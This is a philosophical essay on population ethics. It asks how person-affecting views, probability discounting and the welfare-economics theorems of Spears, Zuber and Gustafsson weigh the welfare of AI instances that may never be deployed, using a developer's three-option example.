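# Weighing the interests of AI minds that may never be deployed

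## Why uncertain deployment is a problem for person-affecting views

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist, how many of them there will be and how good their lives will be. Examples include whether a couple should have another child and how much the living should give up to prevent human extinction. Training an artificial intelligence system and then deciding whether to release it raises a similar question, if the running copies of the system are beings whose lives can go well or badly. The trained system already exists as a program, but whether anyone will exist to benefit or suffer depends on deployment, the release of the system for use so that copies of it run.

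The total view, the simplest theory in population ethics, holds that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total welfare, no matter whose it is. Welfare here means how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it, and a life is worth living if its welfare is above zero. According to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, this means we can improve the world either by making existing lives better or by adding more good ones.

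Since real choices rarely have certain outcomes, the total view needs a rule for risk. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, describe the natural one. List the states, that is, the ways the uncertain facts might turn out. For each state, add up the welfare in the population that would result, multiply by the probability of the state, and sum the products:

V = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … + pₘWₘ

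Here pₖ is the probability of state k and Wₖ is the total welfare in that state. This is the expected total view, on which a merely possible life adds to an option's value in proportion to the probability that the life will exist.

Many people are reluctant to accept what this implies. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, imagines a future of 10²⁰ flourishing lives and calculates that a one-in-a-billion chance of securing it would justify destroying ten times the total welfare of the eight billion people now alive.

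Person-affecting views reject an early step in this reasoning. They start from the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* takes from Derek Parfit, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If a certain happy person is never created, that is bad for no one. According to Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, many of these theories rest on the claims that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some person, and that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing. Together, these claims imply that we have no reason to create someone just because she would be happy. Such views also typically never require us to make it more likely that extra people exist.

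The many person-affecting views hold that the welfare of beings whose existence depends on the choice counts for less than that of others, or that it gives no reason to create them. Whether this is right remains contested. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit asked whether the existence of more people with lives worth living would in itself be better, and reported that some say no, some say yes and some have no view.

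Bad lives need separate treatment. Pummer (2024) gives a pair of cases in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. Pressing one button would create Eve, who would enjoy sixty years of happiness with no suffering, without making anyone else worse off. Pressing a second button would do the same for Zeke, except that he would have sixty years of suffering and no happiness. If you don't press the first button, Eve never exists and so can't complain, but if you press the second, Zeke exists and has a very good complaint. The claim that we ought not to create bad lives but are not required to create good ones is called the procreation asymmetry. In a talk on his paper, Thomas explains its appeal by saying that creating a miserable person makes a victim, while failing to create a happy person does not.

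The best-known problem for person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. In Pummer's version, a policy of cutting carbon emissions would make the eight billion people alive now slightly worse off and give the trillions who live two centuries from now much better lives. It would also change when people conceive children, so the trillions who would live under the policy are different people from those who would live without it. If the people born without the policy would still have lives worth living, business as usual is not worse for any of them, yet it seems plainly wrong.

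Person-affecting theorists disagree about how to respond. Narrow views compare welfare only for the same individual, while wide views also count replacing one being with a different, better-off one as an improvement. Thornley notes that if we must create either Healthy, at welfare 100, or Unhealthy, at welfare 1, a narrow view permits either choice and a wide view requires us to create Healthy.

### Whose welfare counts

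A person-affecting theorist has to say which beings count in full. Greaves's *Population axiology* sets out three answers, each of which is hard to accept even when every outcome is certain.

Under presentism, only beings who exist at the time of the choice count. Greaves compares two futures whose people are all yet to be born, one in which everyone is in bliss and one in which everyone is in hell. A presentist has to rank the two as equally good. Unsurprisingly, the view has few if any serious defenders.

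Necessitarianism is more defensible. It holds that we should count necessary beings, who will exist whichever available option we choose, but not contingent beings, who exist under some options and not others. The problem is that whether someone is necessary depends on which options are available. Suppose a woman will exist under both of two options, one of which is far better for her. The necessitarian prefers that one. If we add a third option under which she never exists, her welfare no longer bears on the comparison between the first two, even if nobody intends to take the third.

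Actualism, which Greaves thinks is perhaps the most popular of the three, restricts concern to beings who exist or will in fact exist. The ranking of two options can then depend on which one comes about. One option might produce people with blissful lives, and the other entirely different people with mediocre lives. If we choose the second, the people with mediocre lives are the actual ones, so their lives count in favour of our choice.

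Each view can be strict or moderate. A strict version gives beings outside the favoured group no weight, while a moderate version gives them some, but less than the others. These labels are Nick Beckstead's. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions the two chapters of his dissertation that argue against the two kinds. A theorist who wants to keep the procreation asymmetry has to make an exception to the strict version for bad lives, since a rule that ignored all contingent beings would ignore Zeke.

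### A system that may never run

Suppose a developer has finished training a system but has not decided whether to release it. The release will depend on test results, regulators and the developer's own later decisions. If the system is released, 1,000 instances (running copies) of it will run, and otherwise none ever will. Today the developer has three options.

| Option | Chance of release | Welfare of each instance, if it runs | Expected total welfare |
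|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave things alone | 0.4 | 5 | 2,000 |
| B: improve the instances' lives | 0.4 | 8 | 3,200 |
| C: make release likelier | 0.64 | 5 | 3,200 |

The figure for A is 0.4 × 1,000 × 5, and the others are calculated in the same way. B and C tie by design. B changes only the welfare in A, multiplying it by 1.6, while C changes only the probability, by the same factor, so each gains 1,200 over A on the expected total view.

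A person-affecting theorist wants there to be a reason to choose B over A, because B makes things better for the instances if there are any. But she wants there to be no reason to choose C over A, because all C does for the instances is make them more likely to exist.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) contains a principle that supports B over A. The principle, called Personal Good, applies when every possible individual has the same probability of existing under two options. If one option gives each individual at least as high a chance of a life at least as good as any given level, it is at least as good overall. If it also gives someone a strictly higher chance for some level, it is better. B meets both conditions, because each instance has a 0.4 chance of existing under either option, and its chance of a life at level 8 rises from zero under A to 0.4 under B. The principle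 assumes nothing about the value of not existing, so person-affecting theorists can accept it, although not every philosopher does. It doesn't apply to C, where the probabilities of existence differ.

As for the reason against counting C's gain, it is just the familiar claim that we need not make happy people, carried over to probabilities. (If each instance's welfare were −5, the procreation asymmetry would instead give the developer a reason to avoid C.)

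The example makes two assumptions that someone could reasonably reject. The first is that the instances are moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake, which is open to serious doubt. The second is that each instance is a separate being. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or a further instantiation of the original. If copies are further instantiations, the example has one possible beneficiary, not a thousand. Thornley's case against person-affecting views relies on a human version of this puzzle, in which surgeons split Anna's brain, two people wake up, and the theorist must say whether either is "extra".

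This also assumes that the same 1,000 possible beings are at stake under all three options. If improving the system changed which beings would run, B would be like the carbon policy, and on a narrow view it would benefit nobody.

### What probability does to the simple rules

If we compare only A and B, the chance of release is the same under both, so the choice between them doesn't affect how likely the instances are to exist. The instances are therefore not contingent beings in the defined sense. But they are not necessary beings either, because necessary beings exist whichever option the developer takes, and these instances will probably never exist. Philosophers devised the two categories for cases with known outcomes.

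A strict necessitarian might insist that a being counts only if it is certain to exist under every option. Then none of the instances counts, and B is no better than A, even if the chance of release is 0.99. Uncertainty alone has the same effect here as adding a third option did in Greaves's objection.

The same problem arises outside software. No future being is certain to exist, and a particular future human's chance is far lower than 0.4. A split-second delay at conception would very probably produce a different child, so some philosophers argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that before the choice any particular future child's chance of existing is very small under every option. The blog post *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) makes the related point that almost any act of ours will soon change who is born on Earth. It cites the philosopher Michael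 Plant, who concludes that, roughly speaking, the welfare of future entities does not count, and that we should attend to long-lived creatures already here, humans and dogs rather than chickens and ants. The post suggests exceptions, such as distant aliens whom the effects of our acts have yet to reach, but a system on a developer's servers is not one of them. For most practical purposes, then, a necessitarian who demands certainty is a presentist and has to answer the objection about the people in hell.

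Person-affecting views still face problems if they count every being whose chance of existing meets some threshold, rather than only those certain to exist. Suppose the threshold is one half. It is hard to see why one half would be better than 0.3 or 0.7, or why a thousand beings should go from counting for nothing to counting in full when their chances rise from 0.49 to 0.51. Any substantial threshold would also exclude all future humans, because no particular future person comes near it, even when it is practically certain that someone will exist and suffer.

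A worse problem than arbitrariness is that no cut-off, used to decide whose expected welfare to add up, gives a reason to choose B and none to choose C. If we apply the cut-off to each option separately, there are three cases. With a cut-off of 0.4 or lower, the instances count under every option, and the totals are 2,000, 3,200 and 3,200, as on the expected total view. With a cut-off above 0.64, they count under none, and all three options score zero. With a cut-off in between, they count only under C, which scores 3,200 while A and B score zero, the reverse of what the theorist wanted. Requiring a being to meet the cut-off under every option removes this last case, but B and C score the same in the other two.

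Thomas shows that a rule based on certainty also fails when someone is almost certain not to exist. In his example, Adam exists whatever we do. Act 1 gives Adam and Eve 10 each. Act 2 gives Adam 10 and ensures that Eve never exists, which the procreation asymmetry permits. Act 3 gives Adam 15, and Eve exists, also at 15, only if a tossed coin lands on its edge. Suppose we count non-existence as zero and measure harm by lost expected welfare, but make an exception for people who are certain not to exist. Act 2 is then permissible. Under Act 3, Eve might exist, so the exception doesn't apply and she suffers a harm of almost 10, which outweighs Adam's gain of 5. It is hard to believe that Act 2 could be permissible and Act 3 forbidden when the only difference for Eve is that Act 3 gives her a minuscule chance of a very good life.

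The other simple views do no better with the developer's choice. For a presentist, B is pointless because the instances are future beings. An actualist needs to know whether the release will happen, which the developer does not know. Worse, if C causes the release, it creates the very beings whose good lives then count in its favour. Giving every uncertain being half weight does not help either. The totals become 1,000, 1,600 and 1,600, so both reasons are weaker but B and C are still tied.

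Risk is also a problem for the procreation asymmetry. Thomas imagines that we can create Eve, who will have a wonderful life, at level 100, unless a coin lands on its edge, in which case her life will be slightly bad, at −1. If we try to minimise expected harm, and not creating her harms no one, we must not create her. Anyone might have a bad life, so the same reasoning counts against creating almost anyone, and it would also count against deploying almost any AI mind.

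These gaps also appear in everyday cases. Arrhenius and Stefánsson describe a policy that raises the cost of childcare, after which some couples will have a child only if they happen to find well-paid jobs. Person-affecting theories have mostly not settled how, if at all, the probability that those children never exist should affect our judgement of the policy, and Thornley still describes extending these theories to risky cases as an open question. Since cut-offs fail, the obvious alternative is to increase a being's weight smoothly with its chance of existing, so that an instance with a 0.4 chance gets 0.4 of the full weight.

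## Discounting each possible being by its chance of existing

Plain statements of this proposal appear in two threads on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* (tlevin, 2022) collects examples to put to people who say that only those alive now matter. In one, a kindergarten curriculum takes six years to reach the classroom, and most of the children it helps are five, so they had not been born when work on it began. If only existing people counted, the year spent writing it would have been worthless, but a year spent on a second-grade curriculum would not, because those older children were already alive.

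When a commenter asked whether people who may never exist have any moral status, tlevin replied that their interests should count in proportion to their chance of existing. In August 2022, it was about 99.9% certain that people would be born in 2024, so tlevin held that their interests should count 99.9% as much as those of people already alive. The interests of people who would exist in only 0.1% of possible futures should count 0.1% as much.

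tlevin's main reason is the familiar one that nobody in the future is certain to exist, since an asteroid, a pandemic or a rogue AI might get there first. The proposal also avoids an arbitrary cut-off. tlevin imagines a 98% chance that 8 billion people will be alive in 2030, an 80% chance of another 300 million, 50% for 200 million more, 20% for a further 200 million and 2% for a last billion (the post has "billion" for some of the millions, an evident slip). Weighting each group by its chance gives the equivalent of 8.24 billion people who count in full. A cut-off at one half gives 8.5 billion and ignores the other 1.2 billion.

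Lemien (2022) raised the same idea in an unpolished draft, *Should we discount future people in proportion to the probability of them not existing?* Lemien rejects discounting people merely because they live later, but suggests that Alice, born in 2020, might take priority over Bob, expected in 2030, and Bob over Carl, expected in 2040, because Bob may never exist and Carl's existence is even less certain. A commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that we should absolutely discount in this way, and that doing so is "totally fair" to future people because, to the extent that they exist, we treat them as just as important as anyone else.

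### Belief as all or nothing

Noah Scales, who argued with tlevin in the comments, does not weight possible beings by their chance of existing. For Scales, "belief in a future is a binary thing", so a group of people has full moral status if Scales believes they will exist, however far off they are, and none otherwise. Scales therefore gives no weight to ghosts, which have some chance of existing because science might one day invent them, or to the trillions of people who might live in a distant future that Scales doesn't expect to happen.

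Most of us reason like this about ghosts. But Scales also admits to acting as if the future were known when it isn't, on the grounds that such mistakes tend not to matter much. That is harder to accept when a being's chance of existing is 0.4. Suppose a developer has ten trained systems, each with an independent 0.4 chance of release. If the developer thinks like Scales and disbelieves in anything with a probability below 0.5, they will give no weight to the instances of any of the ten systems. Yet there is a 99.4% chance that at least one system will run, and on average four will. Lowering the probability required for belief only brings back the cut-offs that failed before.

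Scales holds a second view that doesn't depend on the first. Another commenter, Robi Rahman, described a choice between bednets for elderly people in malarial areas and sea walls in Bangladesh. The bednets bring benefit X. The sea walls bring benefit Y to people who will exist anyway, and benefit Z because those people will then have children who would not otherwise have lived. Rahman asked whether the right comparison was between X and Y, without Z, and Scales said yes. This answer is person-affecting, and someone who discounts by probability can't give it, because if the extra children are 90% likely to exist when the walls are built, they count at 90% of full weight.

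### Why the rule is the expected total view

Number all the possible beings. Write qᵢ for the chance that being i exists under an option, and wᵢ for its welfare if it does exist (or its average welfare, if that varies from state to state). The discounting rule multiplies the two and adds up the results:

D = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₙwₙ

The expected total view calculates V state by state instead. In each state where a being exists, it contributes its welfare times the probability of that state, and in the other states it contributes nothing. Its contributions to V across all the states add up to qᵢwᵢ, which is also its contribution to D. Since this holds for every being, D and V are the same total, added up in a different order.

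For instance, Option A's 2,000 can be calculated by state, as 0.4 × 5,000, or by being, as 1,000 instances contributing 0.4 × 5 = 2 each. The total would be the same if each instance had its own independent 0.4 chance of running, instead of all of them running together or not at all.

Thomas warns that theories based on each person's expected welfare risk the same collapse. If they treat non-existence as zero welfare, they are "in danger of lapsing into Totalism", his name for the expected total view.

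Options B and C therefore tie at 3,200, as they did before. To see what has gone missing, split the change in one instance's contribution into two parts. If its chance of existing goes from q to q′ and its welfare from w to w′, the change is:

q′w′ − qw = q(w′ − w) + (q′ − q)w′

The first part is the gain from making the being's life better, weighted by the chance that it would have existed anyway. The second is the gain from making it more likely to exist. For option B, the first part is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the second is zero. For option C, the first is zero and the second is 0.24 × 5 = 1.2. The discounting rule counts both parts at the same rate, whereas a person-affecting theorist wants to count the first but not, for good lives, the second.

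This rule also shares the total view's other problems. Arrhenius and Stefánsson describe one that arises only under risk, the Risky Very Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 instances at welfare 100 for certain, which scores 100,000. The alternative has a 99% chance of 1,000 instances at −100 and a 1% chance of 20 million instances at welfare 1, just barely worth living. Its score is −99,000 + 200,000 = 101,000, so the rule recommends it. For any chance of misery short of certainty, a large enough population in the unlikely outcome produces the same result. Few people drawn to the procreation asymmetry will want to accept a 99% chance of suffering for the sake of lives that no one would miss if they were never created.

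### Is the collapse harmless?

Someone might reply that this is no objection, because the discount was always just ordinary expected value. Several of Lemien's examples fit this reading. A parent puts money into a college savings plan, but the child might decide to get a job instead. A friend promises to pay you in ten years but might be robbed first. Nobody matters less in either case, and the discount measures only the chance that the benefit never arrives.

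Economists have derived the same discount from the aim of maximising expected total welfare. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) call it extinction discounting and weight each generation by its probability of existing. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving each century, people ten centuries from now get a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. This still treats all individuals equally, provided they exist, which is much the same as Dickens's point about fairness.

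The reply seems right as an account of uncertainty. Improving the instances' lives is worth 1,200 rather than 3,000, because there is a 60% chance that the improvement will benefit nobody. Person-affecting theorists need this discount as much as anyone else.

The reply doesn't settle whether option C achieves anything. Expected value is a way to weigh a good by its probability, but it can't establish whether an extra happy life is a good. The rule takes this for granted when it assigns 5 to existing and zero to not existing. tlevin acknowledges this and relies on an intuition: tlevin's own life has been pretty good, which prompts some gratitude towards the people who made it more likely and anger at those who made it less likely, for example by nuclear brinkmanship.

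In a related argument, Chichilnisky and colleagues imagine an initial position in which even a person's eventual existence is a matter of risk, so a larger population means a better chance of existing. If you think that existing can't be better for someone than not existing, you have no reason to want that better chance, and the argument won't persuade you. When the rule reduces to the total view, that is no loss to people who already hold that view, but it removes a person-affecting theorist's reason for having a separate one.

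Commenters in both threads also argued from parity that if we discount people who may exist now only by their probability of existing, we should do the same for people who may exist later. Lixiang imagined people stuck at the bottom of a well, where we don't know whether there are two of them or ten, and would give each possibility half weight, which works out at six people. Banon used a well with between one and five people in it, and found it hard to argue that we should discount uncertain people by more than their probability of existing.

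The argument supports B over A. The rescuers are like someone who can improve the instances' lives without affecting whether they run. But the rescuers can't change how many people are down the well, so the case has no counterpart to C. Lixiang suspects that uncertainty about one's own undecided choices needs separate treatment and finds discounting for it "rather more bizarre".

### Discounting twice

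The phrase "counts 0.1% as much" could also mean that a merely possible being's interests matter less in themselves. The rule would then differ from an ordinary expected-value calculation, because we would still have to allow for the chance that the being never exists. We would multiply its expected welfare by its existence probability twice, so each being would contribute q²w instead of qw. None of the forum writers proposes squaring the probability, but it is easy to do by accident, by giving beings that may never exist a reduced moral weight and then running a normal expected-value calculation.

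None of them works through a case like the developer's either. The figures in this table come from applying the two readings to that case.

| Option | Chance of release | Welfare | Discounted once | Discounted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave things alone | 0.4 | 5 | 2,000 | 800 |
| B: improve the instances' lives | 0.4 | 8 | 3,200 | 1,280 |
| C: make release likelier | 0.64 | 5 | 3,200 | 2,048 |

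Discounting twice breaks the tie in the wrong direction. Multiplying the instances' welfare by 1.6 multiplies the score by 1.6, while multiplying their chance of existing by 1.6 multiplies the score by 1.6², or 2.56. The rule was meant to give merely possible beings less weight, but it ranks raising their chance of existing above improving their welfare by the same factor.

Discounting twice also leads to poor decisions. Suppose you can rescue one person who is certainly in one well, or search three others, each of which has an independent 50% chance of containing someone. Searching would save 1.5 people on average. But if the 50% chance is applied twice, each possible person counts for only 0.25, for a total of 0.75, and rescuing the one person becomes the better choice. banon found this extra discount hard to defend.

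### When two possible copies might be the same being

Squaring the probability has a stranger effect. Suppose that, under option A, one of two hosting companies will run the system if it is released, and each is equally likely to be chosen. The software, the number of instances and their welfare are the same either way. Are the 1,000 instances that the first company might run the same possible beings as the 1,000 that the second might run?

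If they are the same beings, each has a 0.4 chance of existing, and the score is 1,000 × 0.4² × 5 = 800. If they aren't, there are two sets of 1,000 beings, at most one of which will ever exist, and each being has a 0.2 chance. Each set then scores 1,000 × 0.2² × 5 = 200, for a total of 400. The option is worth twice as much under the first description as under the second, even though no one could observe any difference between them. Under the single discount, it is worth 2,000 on both descriptions.

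We have some idea how to answer such questions about human beings, since a child from a different egg and sperm usually counts as a different child. The answers are much less clear for software. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) asks which processes in a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, belong to the same mind, and concludes that perhaps no single answer will prove clearly correct. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether there is one agent or seventeen. We might count by model, by instance or by shared goals.

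*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) surveys the recent dispute over whether to study the model, the instance or the persona (the character the model presents to users). According to the paper, a discussion from the AI company Anthropic favours the Assistant persona over the underlying model as the object of moral consideration. If that is right, the same character would run no matter which company won the contract, so its chance of existing is 0.4. If a being is instead tied to a particular run on particular machines, its chance is 0.2.

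A persona view also brings back the question of whether 1,000 copies running side by side are one being or many. That is a separate question, which also arises under the total view. The paper likewise distinguishes the identity of a functional self from the number of times it is realised. Only the double discount makes an option's value depend on whether copies in different possible outcomes, which will never run together, are the same being.

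This can change which option scores highest. Suppose the original company would host the system under A and B, but option C makes release more likely by bringing in a second company, so that each has a 0.32 chance of running it. If the possible copies are the same beings at either company, C scores 2,048, more than B's 1,280. If they are different beings, C scores 2 × 1,000 × 0.32² × 5 = 1,024, less than B. The developer would have to settle this question of personal identity before deciding whether to improve the system.

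Option A's score falls further, to 800/N, if the release could produce any one of N equally likely sets of distinct beings. With a thousand sets, the score is 0.8. Suppose each instance would have a life at −5, and a random number drawn at launch would determine which of a thousand sets came to exist. The expected suffering would be 2,000 units with or without the draw, but the draw would reduce its weight from 800 to 0.8.

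Human beings are already in roughly this position. tlevin's 99.9% was the chance that there would be people born in 2024, while the chance that any particular child would be born was minute. Discounting each possible child's interests by that minute chance once doesn't shrink the total weight given to future generations, because the chances of all the possible children add up to the expected number of actual ones. If the discount is applied twice, the sum is close to zero, and future generations have almost no weight in the calculation.

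Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism*, avoid this problem without adopting the total view. They describe each possible individual by lifetime wellbeing and probability of existence, and define the probability adjusted population size as the sum of the probabilities. Option A has a probability adjusted population size of 400, whether it involves 1,000 possible beings at 0.4 or 2,000 at 0.2. Their axioms imply that replacing one possible individual with two others at the same wellbeing, whose probabilities sum to the original's, makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

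Their rule then lines people up from worst off to best off, gives each a stretch of the line equal to their probability of existing, and reduces the weight steadily along it. If we apply it to the developer's case, ignoring everyone else, counting welfare above zero at face value and reducing the weight by about 0.1% per place, A scores about 1,648, B 2,637 and C 2,364. Improving lives now beats promoting release, and would at any positive rate of reduction. But C still beats A by a wide margin, so the rule doesn't give the person-affecting theorist the result she wanted either.

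If a being's weight, f(q), is never negative and depends only on its own chance of existing, q, then neither squaring nor any other curve can both separate B from C in the way the theorist wants and ignore which possible copies are identical. A reason for B over A requires f(0.4) to be above zero, and having no reason for C over A requires f(0.64) to be no greater than f(0.4). If the same is to hold for every pair of probabilities, the weight can never rise as existence becomes more likely, so a being with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing must count at least as much as one who is certain to exist. For the score not to depend on whether two possible copies are the same being, f(0.2) + f(0.2) must equal f(0.4), and likewise for other probabilities. This forces f to be proportional to q, which is the single discount again and cannot meet both of the first two conditions. Economists have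 proved theorems with similar conclusions.

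## Theorems that lead from uncertain existence to the total view

A person-affecting theorist can dismiss the discounting rule because its formula assumes that extra happy lives have value. Some theorems in welfare economics are harder to dismiss because they start from axioms, general principles about when one option is better than another, and show that only rules of a certain form satisfy all of them. Anyone who rejects that form has to give up at least one axiom.

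### Better lives for those likelier to exist

Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, rank lotteries over outcomes, where an outcome specifies who exists and how well each life goes. They assume five fairly standard axioms:

- Strong Pareto: if the same people exist in two certain outcomes, and the first is better for someone and worse for no one, the first is better.
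- Anonymity: two certain outcomes with the same number of people and the same welfare levels are equally good, whoever the people are.
- Continuity: with a fixed population, tiny changes in welfare never make the ranking jump.
- Social expected utility: each outcome has a value, and lotteries rank by their probability-weighted average value.
- Minimal existence of a critical level: for at least one population there is a critical level, a level of welfare at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse.

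They then add their own axiom, "No leveling down for probabilistic lives". Suppose one of two possible people would have a better life than the other, and two options differ only in how they divide a fixed total chance of existing between them. Everyone else has the same chance of existing, and the same welfare if they exist, under both options. Under this axiom, the option that gives the larger share to the person with the better life is better.

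Their example has four equally likely states and three possible people, whom I'll call Una, Vic and Wes. A dash means the person doesn't exist.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Chance of existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1: Una | 2 | 2 | – | – | 1/2 |
| Lottery 1: Vic | – | – | – | 1 | 1/4 |
| Lottery 1: Wes | – | 1 | – | – | 1/4 |
| Lottery 2: Una | 2 | – | – | – | 1/4 |
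| Lottery 2: Vic | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Lottery 2: Wes | – | 1 | – | – | 1/4 |

Wes's prospects are the same under both lotteries, and on average one person exists under each. Lottery 1 gives the larger chance of existing to Una, who would have the better life, so Lottery 1 is better according to the axiom.

A rival rule from the economist Marc Fleurbaey ranks Lottery 2 higher. For each state, it finds the welfare level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, then averages these levels over the states. With the square-root scale that Spears and Zuber use, and an empty world counted as zero, Lottery 1 scores about 1.11 and Lottery 2 scores 1.25. Spears and Zuber attribute the gap to inequality, because Una and Wes would both exist, at different welfare levels, in state 2 of Lottery 1. But inequality explains very little of it, since plain averages, which involve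 no aversion to inequality, give 1.125 and 1.25. Most of the gap comes from state 3, where Lottery 1 leaves the world empty, so the example is a stronger objection to averaging than to egalitarianism.

Spears and Zuber prove that a ranking satisfies all six axioms if and only if it follows this formula:

V = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₘSₘ

Here pₖ is again the probability of state k, and Sₖ is the sum of g(w) − g(c) over everyone who exists in that state, where w is each person's welfare. The function g can be any continuous function that rises with welfare, and c is the critical level. They call this family of rules expected critical-level generalized utilitarianism.

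The axioms imply that people's values should be summed, even though none of them refers to addition. Suppose one lottery gives three possible people a one-third chance of all existing together, with nobody existing otherwise. A second lottery gives each of them a separate one-third chance of existing, so that exactly one will exist. If the first lottery were better, it would still be better after we changed the second lottery by moving a tiny amount of probability from one of the three to a fourth person with a better life. But the new axiom makes the altered lottery better than the first, so the first can't have been better. The same argument with a worse-off fourth person rules out the opposite ranking, so the two lotteries are equally good. The value of three people existing together is therefore the sum of their separate values.

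In other words, the axiom makes it irrelevant who exists alongside whom. An egalitarian can reasonably object to that.

Spears and Zuber reach the same family in two other ways, both keeping the five standard axioms. The first replaces the new axiom with two others. One says that people who exist at the same welfare level whatever happens must not affect the ranking. The other says that if everyone has the same welfare, ten billion lives for certain must be exactly as good as an even chance of five or fifteen billion. The second way requires that a lottery over a fixed population is better if it is better for each member taken alone, and that the value of adding a risk-free life doesn't depend on what other people face.

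They acknowledge that every rule in the family has two drawbacks: it is neutral about large risks to the size of the population, and it ignores how newcomers affect inequality.

### What the formula leaves open

The total view is the member of this family with g(w) = w and c = 0. The axioms don't require either, and other members give different verdicts on the developer's three options. (A gives each of 1,000 instances a 0.4 chance of a life at level 5, B raises the level to 8, and C raises the chance to 0.64.)

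| Member of the family | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 2,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Welfare at face value, critical level 2 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,920 |
| Welfare at face value, critical level 5 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Square root of welfare, critical level 0 | 894 | 1,131 | 1,431 |

When welfare counts at face value, B beats A by 1,200 whatever the critical level c, because the same expected number of instances exists under both. C's advantage over A is 240 × (5 − c), which falls to zero when c is 5. At that level there is a reason to choose B over A but none to choose C over A, as the person-affecting theorist wanted.

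But this is a coincidence. If the instances' lives were at level 6, there would be a reason to make release more likely, and if they were at level 4, there would be a reason to prevent it, even though those lives are worth living. A positive critical level also leads to what Arrhenius and Stefánsson call the Very Sadistic Conclusion. With c = 5, 110,000 instances with decent lives at level 4 score −110,000, which is worse than the −105,000 for 1,000 instances in misery at −100.

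The last row of the table shows a shift in the opposite direction. A function like the square root gives priority to the worse off by making each extra unit of welfare count for less than the one before. This reduces the value of raising a life from 5 to 8, but an extra life at 5 still counts in full. C therefore beats B, so a theorist who adopts this kind of priority with a critical level of zero is further from a person-affecting view than the total view is.

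### Dominance for people who are sure to exist

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, try to get the same family from weaker assumptions. They don't assume expected utility, or that every pair of risky options is comparable. Their central example has two equally likely states:

| | Ann, first option | Bob, first option | Ann, second option | Bob, second option |
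|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| State 2 | – | 7 | – | 1 |

Ann exists only in state 1, and her life is the same under both options. Bob exists whatever happens. The first option gives him an even chance of 1 or 7, and the second an even chance of 1 or 9, so the second is better for him on any sensible attitude to risk. Since nothing changes for Ann, the second option seems better overall. It also has the higher expected total welfare, 5.5 against 4.5 for the first. But its expected average welfare is lower, 3 against 4, because Bob's good outcome under the second option occurs in the state where Ann also exists.

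The axiom behind this example is Correlated Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals. It applies only if the same people exist in each state under both options, and anyone who exists in only some states has the same welfare in all of those states under both options. One option is then at least as good as the other if we can reshuffle its equally likely states, in the same way for everybody, so that each person who is sure to exist does at least as well in every state as under the other option. It is better if any of these people does strictly better.

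The second main axiom, Social Statewise Dominance, applies to society as a whole. One option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, and better if its outcome is also better in some state. Gustafsson and colleagues also assume that, when outcomes are certain, anonymity and continuity hold and any two outcomes can be compared. Their last axiom is that, for some welfare level c, adding a person at c to a population in which everyone is at c leaves the outcome equally good.

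The proof first shows that a stranger's existence can't change how we rank outcomes for other people. Suppose it did, so that distribution u was at least as good as v for a given group when the stranger existed, but v was better when she didn't. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she exists. One option gives the group u if she exists and v if she doesn't, and the other does the reverse. The first option is at least as good if she exists and better if she doesn't, so it is better by statewise dominance. But the group's members are sure to exist, and both options give them the same chances of u and v. The stranger's life is also the same under both. The dominance axiom for individuals therefore implies that the options are equally good, which contradicts the first being better.

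This leads to a sum for outcomes that are certain. Gustafsson and colleagues extend it to risk by moving people from one state to another. Suppose state 1 contains two people at levels x and y, and state 2 contains two at w and z.

1. Add two strangers to state 1 at the critical level, which changes nothing, and let the same strangers take the places of the two people in state 2, which anonymity allows.
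2. The strangers now exist in both states, so the dominance axiom lets us swap their outcomes. State 1 then contains lives at x, y, w and z, and state 2 contains only two lives at the critical level, which count for nothing.

The value of the original option now depends only on the sum of the four lives in state 1. The same procedure turns any comparison of risky options into a comparison of two risk-free sums, so expected value follows from the axioms and need not be assumed.

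As Gustafsson and colleagues stress, their core axiom never compares life with non-existence. But their proof does, when it adds strangers at level c and treats the outcome as neither better nor worse. In an earlier version of the paper, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber acknowledge that their critical-level axiom assumes a weak comparability between existence and non-existence. They add that they had already assumed this by assuming a complete ranking of certain outcomes. Person-affecting theorists disagree with the total view about this comparison, even though it concerns which outcome is better and not whether existing benefits the person.

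In the developer's case, none of the instances is sure to exist, so the dominance axiom for individuals doesn't apply to their uncertain prospects. B beats A by statewise dominance, because B is better for the same instances if the release happens and makes no difference otherwise. C differs from A only in futures where C causes the release. Whether C is better than A therefore depends on whether a world with 1,000 extra good lives is better than one without them, and the dominance axioms alone don't settle that.

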